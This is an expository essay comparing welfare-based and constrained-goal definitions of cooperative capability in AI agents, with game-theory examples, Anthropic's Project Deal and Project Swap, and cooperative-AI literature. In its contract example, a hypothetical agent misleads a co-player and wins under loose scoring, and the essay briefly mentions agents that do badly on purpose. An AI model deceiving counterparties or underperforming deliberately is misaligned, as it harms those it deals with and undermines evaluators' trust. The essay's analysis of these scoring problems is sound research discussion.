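# Defining cooperative capability: maximising everyone's welfare or pursuing one's own goals cooperatively

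## The two definitions and the game theory they use

An AI assistant that negotiates for one person also affects the other party. Researchers who study cooperation among AI agents (programs that act on someone's behalf, now usually using a large language model) want such assistants to have *cooperative capability*, the abilities that help an agent reach cooperative outcomes. How to score those abilities is an open question. A tester could measure how well everyone fares in the situations the agent enters, or how well the agent does for its own user by fair means.

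In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic let agents running on its Claude models buy and sell the belongings of 69 employees, with no human stepping in once the bargaining began. The company ran several copies of the market in parallel and varied the model behind each agent. In one copy, an agent using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sold a broken folding bike for $38. In another, an agent using the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 sold the same bike, for the same seller and to the same buyer, for $65.

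The two agents did equally well if the result for everyone is what counts, because the extra $27 moves from one colleague to another without changing the sum of their gains (assuming a dollar is worth the same to both). If the result for the user counts, the Opus agent did a much better job, provided that it got its price fairly. Participants rated deals by the two models as about equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale from 1 to 7 with even-handedness in the middle. But Anthropic also found that people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage, so these ratings are weak evidence that the better prices were fair.

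Human lawyers regularly face a version of this problem. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic has been asking law firms how they represent a client while honouring fair outcomes. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, describes the difficulty as being loyal to the client without overriding the other party's interests.

On the *welfare definition*, an agent is cooperatively capable to the degree that its play raises the welfare of all players. On the *constrained-goal definition*, it is cooperatively capable to the degree that it achieves its own goals while meeting a condition of cooperativeness. Either definition risks being vague. Barnett, Wantlin and Adams (2026), in *Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning*, complain that evaluators often judge cooperation by an I'll-know-it-when-I-see-it approach, and that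 the existing formal definitions also cause confusion. It therefore helps to state both definitions exactly, which takes a little game theory.

### A small game

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number representing how good the outcome is for that player. The *focal agent* is the player being assessed, and the others are its *co-players*.

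In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each must swerve or keep going. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, give it these payoffs, with the focal agent's payoff first in each cell here:

| | Co-player swerves | Co-player drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Focal agent swerves | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| Focal agent drives straight | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

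Both drivers want to avoid the crash, but each wants the other to give way. Chicken is therefore a *mixed-motive game*, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Dafoe and colleagues place such games in the broad middle of a range between games of pure common interest, in which whatever raises one player's payoff raises the others' too, and games of pure conflict, in which one player's gain always comes with another's loss. Only pure conflict leaves no room for cooperation, and it is rare. Games with two players and two strategies each fall into 144 distinct types according to how the players rank the outcomes, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

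A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. If the drivers don't choose at random, Chicken has two equilibria, and in each, one driver swerves while the other goes straight. Swerving would lower the payoff of the driver who goes straight from 1.5 to 1, and going straight would lower the payoff of the driver who swerves from 0.5 to 0. Both drivers swerving is not an equilibrium, because either could get 1.5 by going straight instead.

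A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off. Moving from the crash to any other cell is a Pareto improvement, but moving between the other three cells never is, because one player always ends up worse off. Dafoe and colleagues suggest thinking of cooperation in these terms, as a mutually beneficial set of actions when the players could have ended up worse off. By that standard, all three cells without a crash count as cooperation, so it doesn't help to choose among them.

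A *social welfare function* ranks outcomes by combining all players' payoffs into one number. Adding the payoffs gives 2 for each of the three cells without a crash, so those cells tie. Multiplying them gives 1 when both drivers swerve and 0.75 when only one does, so the even split ranks higher. Any definition that refers to "everyone's welfare" has to specify which function it uses.

### From intelligence to cooperative capability

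Both definitions can borrow their form from a well-known attempt to define intelligence in general. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent, a rule that takes everything the agent has seen so far and gives its next action. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simpler environments count more. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low despite its superb chess, because it can do nothing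 useful in other environments. No program can compute K exactly, so Υ is mainly an ideal that practical tests can approximate.

The formula has no separate term for the agent's goal. Legg and Hutter decided against building a goal into each agent because the agent would then have only that goal. Instead, the environment sends a reward signal along with the agent's other observations, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. The environment's designer therefore sets the goal by choosing what to reward. In their example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will come up heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right.

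Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, extend Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence to *cooperative intelligence*, an agent's general cooperative capability, which the agent must show with a wide range of co-players as well as in a wide range of environments. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, had earlier defined social intelligence formally as the agent's own expected reward, averaged over environments, the positions it can occupy in each, and the combinations of other agents it meets. They leave the weights in these averages open and acknowledge that the result depends on them.

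The two definitions of cooperative capability fit the same mould. Write u₁ for the focal agent's payoff and u₂, …, uₙ for the payoffs of its co-players. Let E stand for the expected value over a weighted range of games and co-players. Then:

Welfare definition: W(π) = E[ w(u₁, …, uₙ) ]

Constrained-goal definition: C(π) = E[ u₁ ], for agents π that meet condition κ

In these formulas, w is a social welfare function and κ (kappa) is a condition of cooperativeness, such as a ban on deceiving co-players. Both formulas are reconstructions for clarity, not quotations from a particular author. Without κ, C is essentially the measure that Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo proposed.

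The two definitions resemble two perspectives on cooperation problems that Dafoe and colleagues distinguish. From the planner perspective, researchers seek some notion of social welfare for a whole population. From the individual perspective, they seek to achieve one individual's goals in a cooperative setting. The match is loose because a planner usually works through policies and institutions, whereas W is a grade for a single agent. Dafoe and colleagues also expect the perspectives to overlap, because a maximally competent cooperative individual probably has to think about the group as a whole, at least to find changes that would benefit everyone, itself included. Still, C fits better with the scope they give their field, which takes the agents' fundamental preferences as given.

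### Where the definitions agree and where they part

If all players in a game have identical payoffs, the average payoff is u₁, so W equals E[u₁] when w is the average. The condition κ then adds no constraint, as long as it concerns how co-players fare, because an agent cannot gain at the expense of a partner who receives the same payoff. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo define "cooperative social intelligence" for this case, as the capability to get the best performance where other agents share the same rewards. In their formalism, a team is a set of positions that receive equal rewards at every step.

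Even under perfect common interest, the choice of w can matter. If w is the product of the payoffs instead of their average, the two scores still rank sure outcomes the same way but can rank gambles differently. For two players with identical payoffs, a sure 2 each gives a product of 4. An even chance of 0 each or 3 each gives a higher expected product, 4.5, but a lower expected payoff for each player, 1.5.

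The disagreement is much larger in mixed-motive games. Suppose that, in the earlier game of Chicken, half of the co-players always swerve and the other half always drive straight. Three agents take the test: one that always swerves, one that always drives straight, and one that reads its co-player correctly and does the opposite. Their average results are as follows.

| Agent | Own payoff | Sum of payoffs | Product of payoffs |
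|---|---|---|---|
| Always swerves | 0.75 | 2 | 0.875 |
| Always drives straight | 0.75 | 1 | 0.375 |
| Reads its co-player | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |

The agent that always swerves ties for first place when w is the sum and wins outright when w is the product. Yet it ignores everyone else, and the agent it ties with or beats is the only one of the three with any skill at the game. A defender of the welfare definition can fairly answer that one game is a limited test, and that an agent which always gives way would do badly across a wide range of games. The strength of that answer depends on which games are included, because the sum stays the same wherever giving way just shifts payoff from one player to another, as with the price of the bike.

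The constrained-goal result depends on κ. If κ forbids outcomes that allow a Pareto improvement, the agent that always drives straight is excluded, because it crashes into every co-player that does the same. The agent that reads its co-player then scores highest, with 1 against 0.75 for the agent that always swerves. If κ instead forbids taking the larger share when an even split is available, the agent that reads its co-player is excluded too, because it drives straight at those who swerve, and only the agent that always swerves remains.

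How much the two definitions differ depends on how strict κ is. If κ is very loose, C just measures how well an agent achieves its own goals among other agents. If κ is strict enough to admit only play that maximises w, the constrained-goal definition ranks the same agents highest as the welfare definition does. Much of the dispute is about how strict κ should be, so calling an agent "cooperatively capable" without specifying this leaves out most of the definition.

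Choosing games carefully can also narrow the gap. Smith and colleagues consider only settings in which the focal agent can reach its own goal only to the extent that it finds and achieves mutual gains, which in effect makes κ part of the game's rules. Disagreement about how to divide those gains can remain.

### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, separates capabilities, what a system can do, from propensities, what it tends to do. Its companion piece, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, gives examples of propensities, such as valuing a certain concept of fairness, seeking social influence over other agents, vengefulness and spite. The foundation also warns that many capabilities are dual-use. In Chicken, for example, an agent that can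 predict its co-player can avoid a crash with a driver who won't swerve, but it can also take 1.5 from a driver who will.

In this vocabulary, the constrained-goal definition looks odd because it is supposed to define a capability, but whether an agent meets a condition of cooperativeness seems to depend on how it is inclined to behave. In a later experiment, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), Claude agents traded books on behalf of employees. NDTV Profit reports that agents told to negotiate ruthlessly did slightly better than the others, while more cooperative agents sometimes accepted books lower on their own user's list so that every participant would get one. If κ rules out ruthlessness, a line of instructions is enough to make an agent lose its score under C, even though the underlying model can do exactly what it could do before.

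One solution is to treat κ as part of the task. Chess players sometimes give a weaker opponent a queen's head start, and how well someone plays without a queen is still a matter of ability. Similarly, a tester can measure how well a system can do for its user when it is told to stay within κ and is trying to comply. Formally, the score becomes the highest E[u₁] that the system reaches under any instructions that make it comply. A system inclined to cheat could still score well, and the tester would record that inclination separately, as a propensity.

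The welfare definition needs the same repair. An agent that is very good at finding joint gains but has no interest in them will get a low W. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo guard against the opposite mistake when they insist that a sociable agent with poor results is not socially intelligent, but a skilled agent can also get poor results because it is pursuing something else. The original measure of intelligence, Legg and Hutter's Υ, has this feature too. They remark that an agent acting at random has the lowest intelligence, at least among agents that aren't actively trying to do badly. A highly capable agent that was trying to do badly would score even lower, so Υ measures ability only on the assumption that the agent wants the reward. That is easy to assume with one agent and one reward signal, but with several players a tester has to decide whether the focal agent should be trying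 to raise w, or u₁ within the bounds of κ, before using its score as a measure of ability.

In practice it is hard to tell whether a poor result comes from inability or unwillingness. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* points out that testers struggle to distinguish cooperativeness from general reasoning ability in complex scenarios. Even in Chicken, an agent that drives into an oncoming car may have misread its co-player, or it may have read it correctly and refused to give way, and both players get a payoff of 0 in either case.

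## How researchers have worded the definition

Researchers have usually defined cooperative capability in passing, in a sentence or two of a document such as a research agenda, a grant page or an introduction for beginners. Few of these definitions specify whose payoff counts, or how much. The oldest one below concerns how well an agent does for itself. Social welfare becomes more prominent from 2020 on, but the agent's own goals still appear.

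### Shared rewards

In 2014, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo distinguished cooperative from competitive social intelligence. An agent shows the first among others who share its rewards, and the second among others who compete for the same rewards. "Cooperative" here describes the agent's situation rather than its conduct, so a ruthless agent could qualify, although it would only hurt itself by being ruthless towards a partner with the same reward.

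Within a single team, whose members all get the same reward, their measure agrees with the welfare definition. With two teams, the two can disagree. Their example is a robot football match between two teams of five in the RoboCup competition. If one team's gain is the other's loss, a player who passes brilliantly raises its own reward but doesn't change the total for all ten players. That player has cooperative social intelligence in the 2014 sense, but its skill doesn't count under the welfare definition when w is the sum of all payoffs.

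Most bargaining also falls outside this kind of cooperation, because a buyer and a seller can both gain from a deal without getting the same reward. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo call agents who work together for possibly different rewards an "alliance". They chose fixed teams instead because they thought agents with little social intelligence would rarely form alliances on their own. That choice was sensible for a test, but it makes their definition clearest in the one case where the welfare and constrained-goal definitions hardly differ.

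### Joint welfare, with preferences taken as given

In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues centred their definition on welfare, describing cooperative AI as research that tries to "help individuals, humans and machines, to find ways to improve their joint welfare". This defines a field and can't be used directly to score an agent. They list the capabilities separately: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and institutions, meaning the rules and norms that structure behaviour. Some items on the list include properties of hardware rather than of agents. They use "social intelligence" to mean a group's ability to solve its problems by cooperating.

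In a footnote, Dafoe and colleagues apply a Pareto standard to cooperation itself, which is stricter than "joint welfare" might suggest. Suppose one party gains 10 from a deal and the other loses 3. If joint welfare means the sum of their payoffs, it has risen by 7, but the deal isn't a Pareto improvement because one party ends up worse off. The footnote also mentions a weaker standard, Kaldor-Hicks efficiency. The deal meets this one because the winner could give the loser 4 and both would be better off, even if no such transfer takes place. The footnote classifies outcomes, so it can't be used to determine which party had the skill.

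Their distinction between the individual and the planner perspective, which depends on whose welfare a researcher is most concerned with, is more useful for scoring an agent. One of their examples involves self-driving cars. Car A needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic, and car B may make room only if A commits to not staying in B's lane. An engineer who takes the individual perspective tries to build a car that can make this commitment credibly. An engineer who takes the planner perspective might work out the best congestion charge, or design a navigation app that steers all drivers towards a traffic pattern that is better for everyone. The methods also differ, since work on individuals tends to study how to choose well given how others will respond, while work on large populations is more like statistical physics, in that researchers look for nudges and structures that shift the behaviour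 of the whole.

Dafoe and colleagues associate improving an agent's cooperative capabilities mainly with the individual perspective, which seeks "to achieve the goals of an individual in a cooperative setting". So although the field aims at joint welfare, they present the capability as a means to someone's own goals. This is close to the constrained-goal definition, but it has no κ. A cooperative setting is a feature of the game, and an agent can get a good result by lying in a game that offers large mutual gains. They also accept that each perspective can lead to the other, since someone pursuing one individual's goals may end up designing an institution, and a planner may decide that the best policy is to make individuals more competent.

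Dafoe and colleagues' decision to take preferences as given also supports defining cooperative capability by an agent's pursuit of its own goals. They leave it to alignment research to make a machine want what its *principal* (the person or organisation it acts for) wants, which they call a vertical problem. Cooperative AI deals with the horizontal problem of several principals who want different things. A field with this scope can make self-interested people and their agents better at cooperating without making them less self-interested. An agent that cares only about its own user can then have great cooperative capability, which is hard to reconcile with a definition based on everyone's welfare. Still, Dafoe and colleagues write that the preferences of all the principals should be taken into account, which leaves some room for the welfare definition.

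### Capabilities that raise social welfare

By 2022 some researchers wanted a definition that could guide funding. In a seminar on 10 March 2022, *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*, Clifton and Martin (2022) worried that skills which help an agent do well among other agents can also harm social welfare. They argued that the Cooperative AI Foundation should focus on skills that robustly improve social welfare, and that nobody can tell whether this is happening without a rigorous definition and measure of cooperative intelligence. They presented early-stage work on both, with Hernández-Orallo as one of the discussants.

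The researchers use welfare to choose which skills to promote, but that doesn't determine how to define cooperative intelligence. A funder could define it as success at one's own goals within κ and still support only those skills that tend to help everyone.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's website describes cooperative capabilities as "capabilities that lead to increases in social welfare in a wide range of environments". This is the clearest definition in terms of welfare in the literature, and the phrase "in a wide range of environments" resembles Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. The foundation probably wrote this soon after the 2022 seminar, which it calls recent in the same passage, and the text was still online in 2026.

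It differs from W in one respect, though. W grades an agent, whereas the foundation's wording picks out capabilities by their effects. To apply it, a tester would have to compare how everyone fares when an agent has a capability with how everyone fares when it lacks it:

Effect of capability k = W(π with k) − W(π without k)

An agent that achieves a high W only because it is generous gets no credit for that under this definition, unless generosity counts as a capability. A capability's effect on W also depends on who else has it. An ability to make binding promises could do little good if only one agent has it and a lot if everyone does, and the definition doesn't specify which comparison matters. Elsewhere on the same page, the foundation describes cooperative intelligence as the skills required for promoting cooperation, and adds that more research is needed to define these skills fully.

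Others connect capability and welfare more loosely. Hammond, in *Introduction to Cooperative AI*, writes of improving agents' cooperative intelligence "and thus" their ability to increase joint welfare, which suggests that welfare is a result of the intelligence. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), a benchmark based on the board game Diplomacy, defines cooperative capabilities as skills for achieving shared goals and measures them by social welfare.

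### "In ways that also promote social welfare"

*Cooperative AI* (Tilli, 2024), a post for newcomers by a member of the foundation's staff, combines the two ideas in one sentence. It defines cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to reach its own goals "in ways that also promote social welfare", across many environments and with many other agents. The part about the agent's own goals sounds like the constrained-goal definition, and the quoted part sounds like the welfare definition. Which of the two the sentence is closer to depends on what "also" means.

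In a hypothetical example, three AI agents separately negotiate the same contract for a user with the same co-player. Without a deal, the user and the co-player would each get 2. One agent misleads the co-player about the contract, one bargains hard but honestly, and one concedes whenever doing so helps the co-player more than it hurts the user.

| Agent | User's payoff | Co-player's payoff | Sum |
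|---|---|---|---|
| Misleads | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Bargains hard | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Gives ground | 4 | 8 | 12 |

Suppose that promoting social welfare is a constraint an agent has to meet before its user's payoff counts. The winner then depends on what the constraint requires. If the sum of payoffs only has to be higher than it would be without a deal, all three agents qualify and the misleading one wins with a payoff of 6. If nobody may end up worse off than without a deal, the misleading agent doesn't qualify, because its co-player's payoff falls from 2 to 1, and the hard bargainer wins with 5. If an agent has to reach the highest possible sum, which we can take to be 12, only the agent that gives ground qualifies. The word "promote" fits the loosest of these conditions and arguably all of them.

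Social welfare could also be a second objective, traded off against the first. A tester might add the sum to the user's payoff, which gives scores of 13, 14 and 16 and ranks the agent that gives ground first. If the sum is instead given a weight of 0.2, the scores become 7.4, 6.8 and 6.4, and the misleading agent ranks first. The sentence specifies no weight, so it allows either ranking.

The definition may also treat social welfare as a side effect, so that an agent's score is only what it gets for its user. The misleading agent then has the highest score, 6, and its developer can truthfully say that it achieved its goal in a way that also raised the total from 4 to 7. This reading is much less worrying in the settings that Smith and colleagues use, where an agent does well only by achieving mutual gains.

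Tilli paraphrases the idea as achieving the goals "in a way that is also good for everyone", which favours a constraint that nobody loses out. But Tilli offers this paraphrase while explaining why cooperative intelligence at first seemed hard to tell apart from alignment, so it shouldn't be given too much weight. Tilli also calls the definition only the most useful of many, and thinks the field is too new to have one that everybody accepts.

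In its call for work on propensities, the Cooperative AI Foundation distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism, because few people would deploy an altruistic agent that others can exploit. It wants agents that promote mutually beneficial outcomes even when exploiters are around. One way to formalise this is to combine the two parts by reversing the constrained-goal definition, so that the agent should raise w as far as it can while keeping its own payoff above some floor. With a floor of 5 in the example above, the hard bargainer again ranks above the misleading agent, because its sum is 9 and the misleading agent's is 7.

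The Cooperative AI Foundation makes the practical case for such a floor in *Cooperative Agents*, a unit of its online course. It asks readers whether they would pick an assistant that always prioritises the common good or one that prioritises what is best for them, and expects most people and companies to want one that negotiates good deals and protects their interests. That seems right, but it only concerns which agents people will use, and an assistant that nobody wants could still be extremely good at cooperating. The unit also calls a formal definition of a cooperative agent "tricky" and an ongoing area of research.

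Tilli's later piece for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, replaces the single definition with a list of properties to test separately. The list grew out of a workshop in 2025. It puts striving for higher social welfare under altruism, one of an agent's basic motivations, and puts searching for Pareto improvements and being hard to exploit under strategic intelligence. Testing these separately would help with the agent that concedes in the example, because its result of 4 and 8 could come from generosity or from weakness at bargaining, and W is the same in both cases. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, a conference version of the proposal, also separates properties that testers can observe in an isolated agent from those that appear only in relation to other agents. However, a list doesn't rank agents unless someone decides how much each property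 matters.

### What "cooperation" refers to

Cooperative capability is hard to define partly because the word "cooperation" is ambiguous. Nandi and Eliott (2025), in *Cooperation as a Black Box*, ask whether behaviour, intent, task structure or outcome makes something cooperation, and they find that researchers on multi-agent systems use the word in several of these senses. One author says learning agents cooperate when they share information, past experience or learned strategies. Others call a system fully cooperative when all its agents have the same utility function, whatever the agents do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting although both would be better off if neither did, researchers say that even a fixed rule "cooperates" if it does not defect.

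The welfare definition fits the outcome sense. The constrained-goal definition can fit any of the senses, depending on κ. A ban on deception concerns behaviour and probably intent, while a ban on leaving others worse off concerns outcomes. Nandi and Eliott worry most that people will take agents to be morally aligned when their developers have only optimised them for a shared payoff. They argue from selected examples, so their paper doesn't show how common each use is. They deliberately offer no definition of their own.

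A more technical proposal from the same year, *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (2025), considers both an agent's own interests and how well it cooperates with its partners. It requires a socially intelligent agent to have bounded regret with any partner. Regret here is roughly how much more the agent could have earned by always taking the single action that was best in hindsight. The aim is an AI agent that cooperates with members of some population nearly as well as they cooperate with each other, so the standard is lower when the population cooperates poorly.

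The wordings from 2026 are no more uniform. The survey *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes cooperative systems as ones whose agents pursue a shared objective, often a welfare function. In its description of mixed-motive games, each agent balances self-interest against collective welfare, which matches the second-objective reading of Tilli's sentence.

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, also start from welfare. They told ten copies of a language model to maximise the group's total revenue in a game where the agents need pieces of information from each other, and where the sender neither loses nor gains anything by sending a piece. But they use "cooperation" only for passing on information when asked, and call the rest of the job "competence". To separate the two, they had software take over either the requesting or the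 answering. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, reached 17% of the best possible result unaided and 95% when the software answered all requests. It reached 15% when the software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, so Yadav and colleagues attribute its problem to a lack of cooperation.

That is mostly a finding about propensity rather than capability. The distinction looks less clear for the smaller o3-mini. It answered 95% of requests when acting on its own, yet its result fell from 50% to 17% when the software made the requests for it. A general unwillingness to share doesn't explain that drop very well.

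*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) takes almost the opposite view, defining a cooperative agent as one that does joint work that serves its mandate, the job its principal gave it. In a negotiation, an agent can fail to meet this definition by refusing even the coordination that the process requires, or by making substantive concessions just to keep the partnership going. The other side's welfare is not directly part of the criterion. By this definition, the agent that gave ground in the contract example could be too accommodating to count as cooperative, although it has the highest W.

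Both definitions also assume that a tester can tell the focal agent from its co-players. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) questions whether AI agents will, or should, draw a strict line between themselves and others. If ten copies of one model play together, it isn't clear whether u₁ is the payoff of one copy or of all ten. If it is the payoff of all ten, C and W may be the same number.

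The main wordings, shortened, compare as follows.

| Source | Date | Wording | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo | 2014 | Best performance where others share the same rewards | Own goals, no κ |
| Dafoe and colleagues | 2020 | Achieving an individual's goals in a cooperative setting, in a field that aims at joint welfare | Near constrained-goal, κ unstated |
| Clifton and Martin | 2022 | Skills that robustly improve social welfare | Welfare, as a criterion for choosing skills |
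| Cooperative AI Foundation | Undated, probably about 2022 | Capabilities that raise social welfare in many environments | Welfare |
| Tilli | 2024 | Achieving one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare | Ambiguous |
| *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* | 2025 | Bounded regret, and cooperating nearly as well as the population does | Mixed |
| *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* | 2026 | Pursuing a shared objective, often a welfare function | Welfare |
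| Yadav and colleagues | 2026 | Sharing information when asked, to maximise group revenue | Welfare, measured as a propensity |
| *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* | 2026 | Joint work that serves the agent's mandate | Near constrained-goal, as a propensity |

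## Small games that test the welfare definition

The welfare definition is attractive because the researchers ultimately want higher welfare. The Cooperative AI Foundation says its fundamental concern is the benefit of all. Measuring welfare directly is safer than measuring something that usually goes along with it.

### Good intentions are not enough

Nice agents can still do badly under W. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course uses a game called Bach or Stravinsky, in which two friends each choose a concert without talking to each other. If both go to hear Bach, the first friend gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both go to hear Stravinsky, the payoffs are 1 and 2. If they go to different concerts, both get 0. If each friend cares only about the other's payoff, each may go to the concert that the other prefers, and both get 0.

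Two friends who both want the highest sum have a similar problem. The sum is 3 if they meet at either concert, so they don't know which one to choose. If they choose at random, they meet half the time, for an average of 1.5. To do better, they need to share a convention or guess well what the other will do. W is higher for agents that can do this.

In other games, altruists do worse than selfish players even when they coordinate perfectly. Heckathorn (1996) calls one such game the altruist's dilemma and gives the example of an extended family whose senior members had concluded that the adults were spending too much on holiday gifts. Suppose a gift costs the giver 10 and is worth 6 to the receiver. Two people who care only about each other will exchange gifts, and each ends up 4 worse off than if both had kept their money. W is therefore lower for the generous pair than for a selfish pair,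 which is the correct result.

*When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (2006) uses a simple model to show that altruism can create coordination problems where selfish agents have none. It also shows that, even without a coordination problem, agents who care about others, but less than about themselves, can produce lower total welfare than selfish agents. *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (2024) proves that, in the large class of games it covers, altruists can lower welfare only if welfare is a convex function of the share of players using each strategy. If the function is concave, they can only help. Convexity roughly means that a mixed population does worse than the average of the two uniform ones, as when half of all drivers keep left and half keep right.

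Skill also matters when everyone has the same goal. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, by Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, describes two agents that take turns choosing between options with uncertain payoffs and want the highest combined total. The teacher knows the average payoff of every option. The learner doesn't know the averages, can't use the best option, and always repeats whatever has given the best results so far. Suppose the options have average payoffs of 10, 8 and 4, and bad luck has left the learner stuck on the last one. If the teacher uses its turn to demonstrate the middle option, it gives up 2 on average, but the pair gains 4 in every later round if the learner switches. An agent that always took the best option for itself would miss this gain.

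### Ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma

The welfare definition has more trouble with games in which the generous move always raises the total payoff. In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets −0.5 and the defector gets 1.5.

Suppose the focal agent plays ten rounds against each of three co-players. One always cooperates, one always defects, and the third plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. If the focal agent uses one of these strategies itself, the results are as follows, with its own payoff first in each pair.

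| Focal agent | Against always-cooperate | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-defect | Own total | Summed welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | −5, 15 | 15 | 50 |
| Tit-for-tat | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | −0.5, 1.5 | 19.5 | 41 |
| Always-defect | 15, −5 | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 | 16.5 | 11 |

The two criteria rank the strategies differently. Always-cooperate has the highest summed welfare of the three but earns the least for itself. It is also the most exploitable, because a defector earns 15 against it and only 1.5 against tit-for-tat.

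This is because a cooperative move lowers the payoff of the player who makes it by 0.5 and raises the other player's by 1.5, whatever the other player does. Each such move therefore adds 1 to the sum, so W counts cooperative moves. Always-cooperate and tit-for-tat make the same number of them against the first two co-players. Their gap of 9 comes entirely from the nine rounds in which always-cooperate keeps cooperating with a defector after tit-for-tat has stopped.

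If a share d of the co-players always defect, the average combined payoff per match is 20 − 10d for always-cooperate and 20 − 19d for tit-for-tat, so always-cooperate leads whenever there are any defectors. A different welfare function could reverse the order. For example, tit-for-tat leads by 19.5 to 15 if only the worse-off player's payoff in each match counts.

Someone who cares only about the sum could accept the ranking, because giving up 0.5 so that another player gets 1.5 is worthwhile from an impartial point of view, even if that player is a defector. That is a coherent moral position, but it doesn't explain why a strategy that ignores everything its co-players do should count as the most capable.

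### When co-players adapt

A better reply is that real co-players learn from how others treat them. Suppose each co-player chooses whichever of the three strategies earns it the most against the focal agent. Against always-cooperate, defecting earns 15 and cooperating earns 10, so co-players defect and summed welfare falls to 10 per match. Against tit-for-tat, defecting earns 1.5 and cooperating earns 10, so they cooperate and the sum is 20. Over three matches, tit-for-tat now has a summed welfare of 60, always-cooperate 30, and always-defect 0.

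The welfare definition now ranks tit-for-tat first, as the agent's own payoff already did. Tit-for-tat would still rank first if co-players could use strategies beyond these three. A cleverer co-player would cooperate with it for nine rounds and defect in the last, which earns the co-player 10.5 and lowers the sum only from 20 to 19. If only some co-players adapt and the rest remain an even mix of the three strategies, tit-for-tat ranks first once more than 3 in 13 (about 23%) adapt.

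Something similar happens in a population where players copy whoever earns the most. If half always cooperate and half always defect, the cooperators earn 2.5 per match on average and the defectors earn 7.5. Defection spreads until nobody cooperates, and the sum drops to 0. Unconditional cooperation eventually lowers W because it rewards defectors.

The reply works only if the co-players in the test can learn and have enough time to learn. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course distinguishes static agents, which don't change after training, from agents that keep learning while in use. If a tester uses static co-players, rewarding a defector has no consequences during the test, and always-cooperate ranks first. Always-cooperate might then do a lot of harm among users' agents that do learn.

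A player can also take advantage of a partner's learning without lowering the sum of payoffs. The course describes a player in Bach or Stravinsky who always goes to hear Stravinsky. A learning partner never gets a reward for choosing Bach, so it learns to choose Stravinsky too. This is an example of *opponent shaping*, which means choosing one's behaviour for its effect on how the other player learns. Once the partner has given in, the sum is 3 every time, the same as if the two friends took turns. The stubborn player therefore gets the maximum score under W, although its partner always gets the smaller share.

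### Who gets the credit

W also depends on what the co-players do, so the focal agent may not deserve credit for it. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo call social intelligence a relative property for this reason: a score means little until the tester specifies the other agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, summed welfare is 30 both when an agent always defects against three unconditional cooperators and when it always cooperates with three unconditional defectors. The agent makes none of the cooperative moves in the first case and all of them in the second.

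A tester can correct for this by subtracting a baseline, the result that a reference agent would get in the same seat. If the reference agent always defects, it gets 30 against the three cooperators, so the defecting agent contributed nothing. It gets 0 against the three defectors, so the cooperating agent contributed the full 30. If the reference agent always cooperates instead, the contributions become −30 and 0, and the order stays the same.

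The alternative is to give all candidates the same partners and average the results over many partners. Stone and colleagues proposed such a procedure in 2010 for what they call ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent has to work with teammates it has never met. The tester draws a task, forms a random team from a pool of possible teammates, and removes one member at random. Each of two candidates fills the empty place in turn, and the tester records how well the team does. After many repetitions, the candidate whose teams have the higher total score is the better ad hoc team player for that pool and set of tasks.

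This isolates the candidate's contribution because everything else stays the same. But Stone and colleagues designed the procedure for teams whose members share a goal, and it doesn't transfer perfectly to mixed-motive games. They use only teams that could reach a minimum score before the swap. That is sensible in robot football, where a tester would learn little about a new player from a hopeless team. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, a minimum of 15 per match would exclude every pair that includes an unconditional defector. Always-cooperate and tit-for-tat would then tie at 20, because the tester would have removed the only co-player they treat differently.

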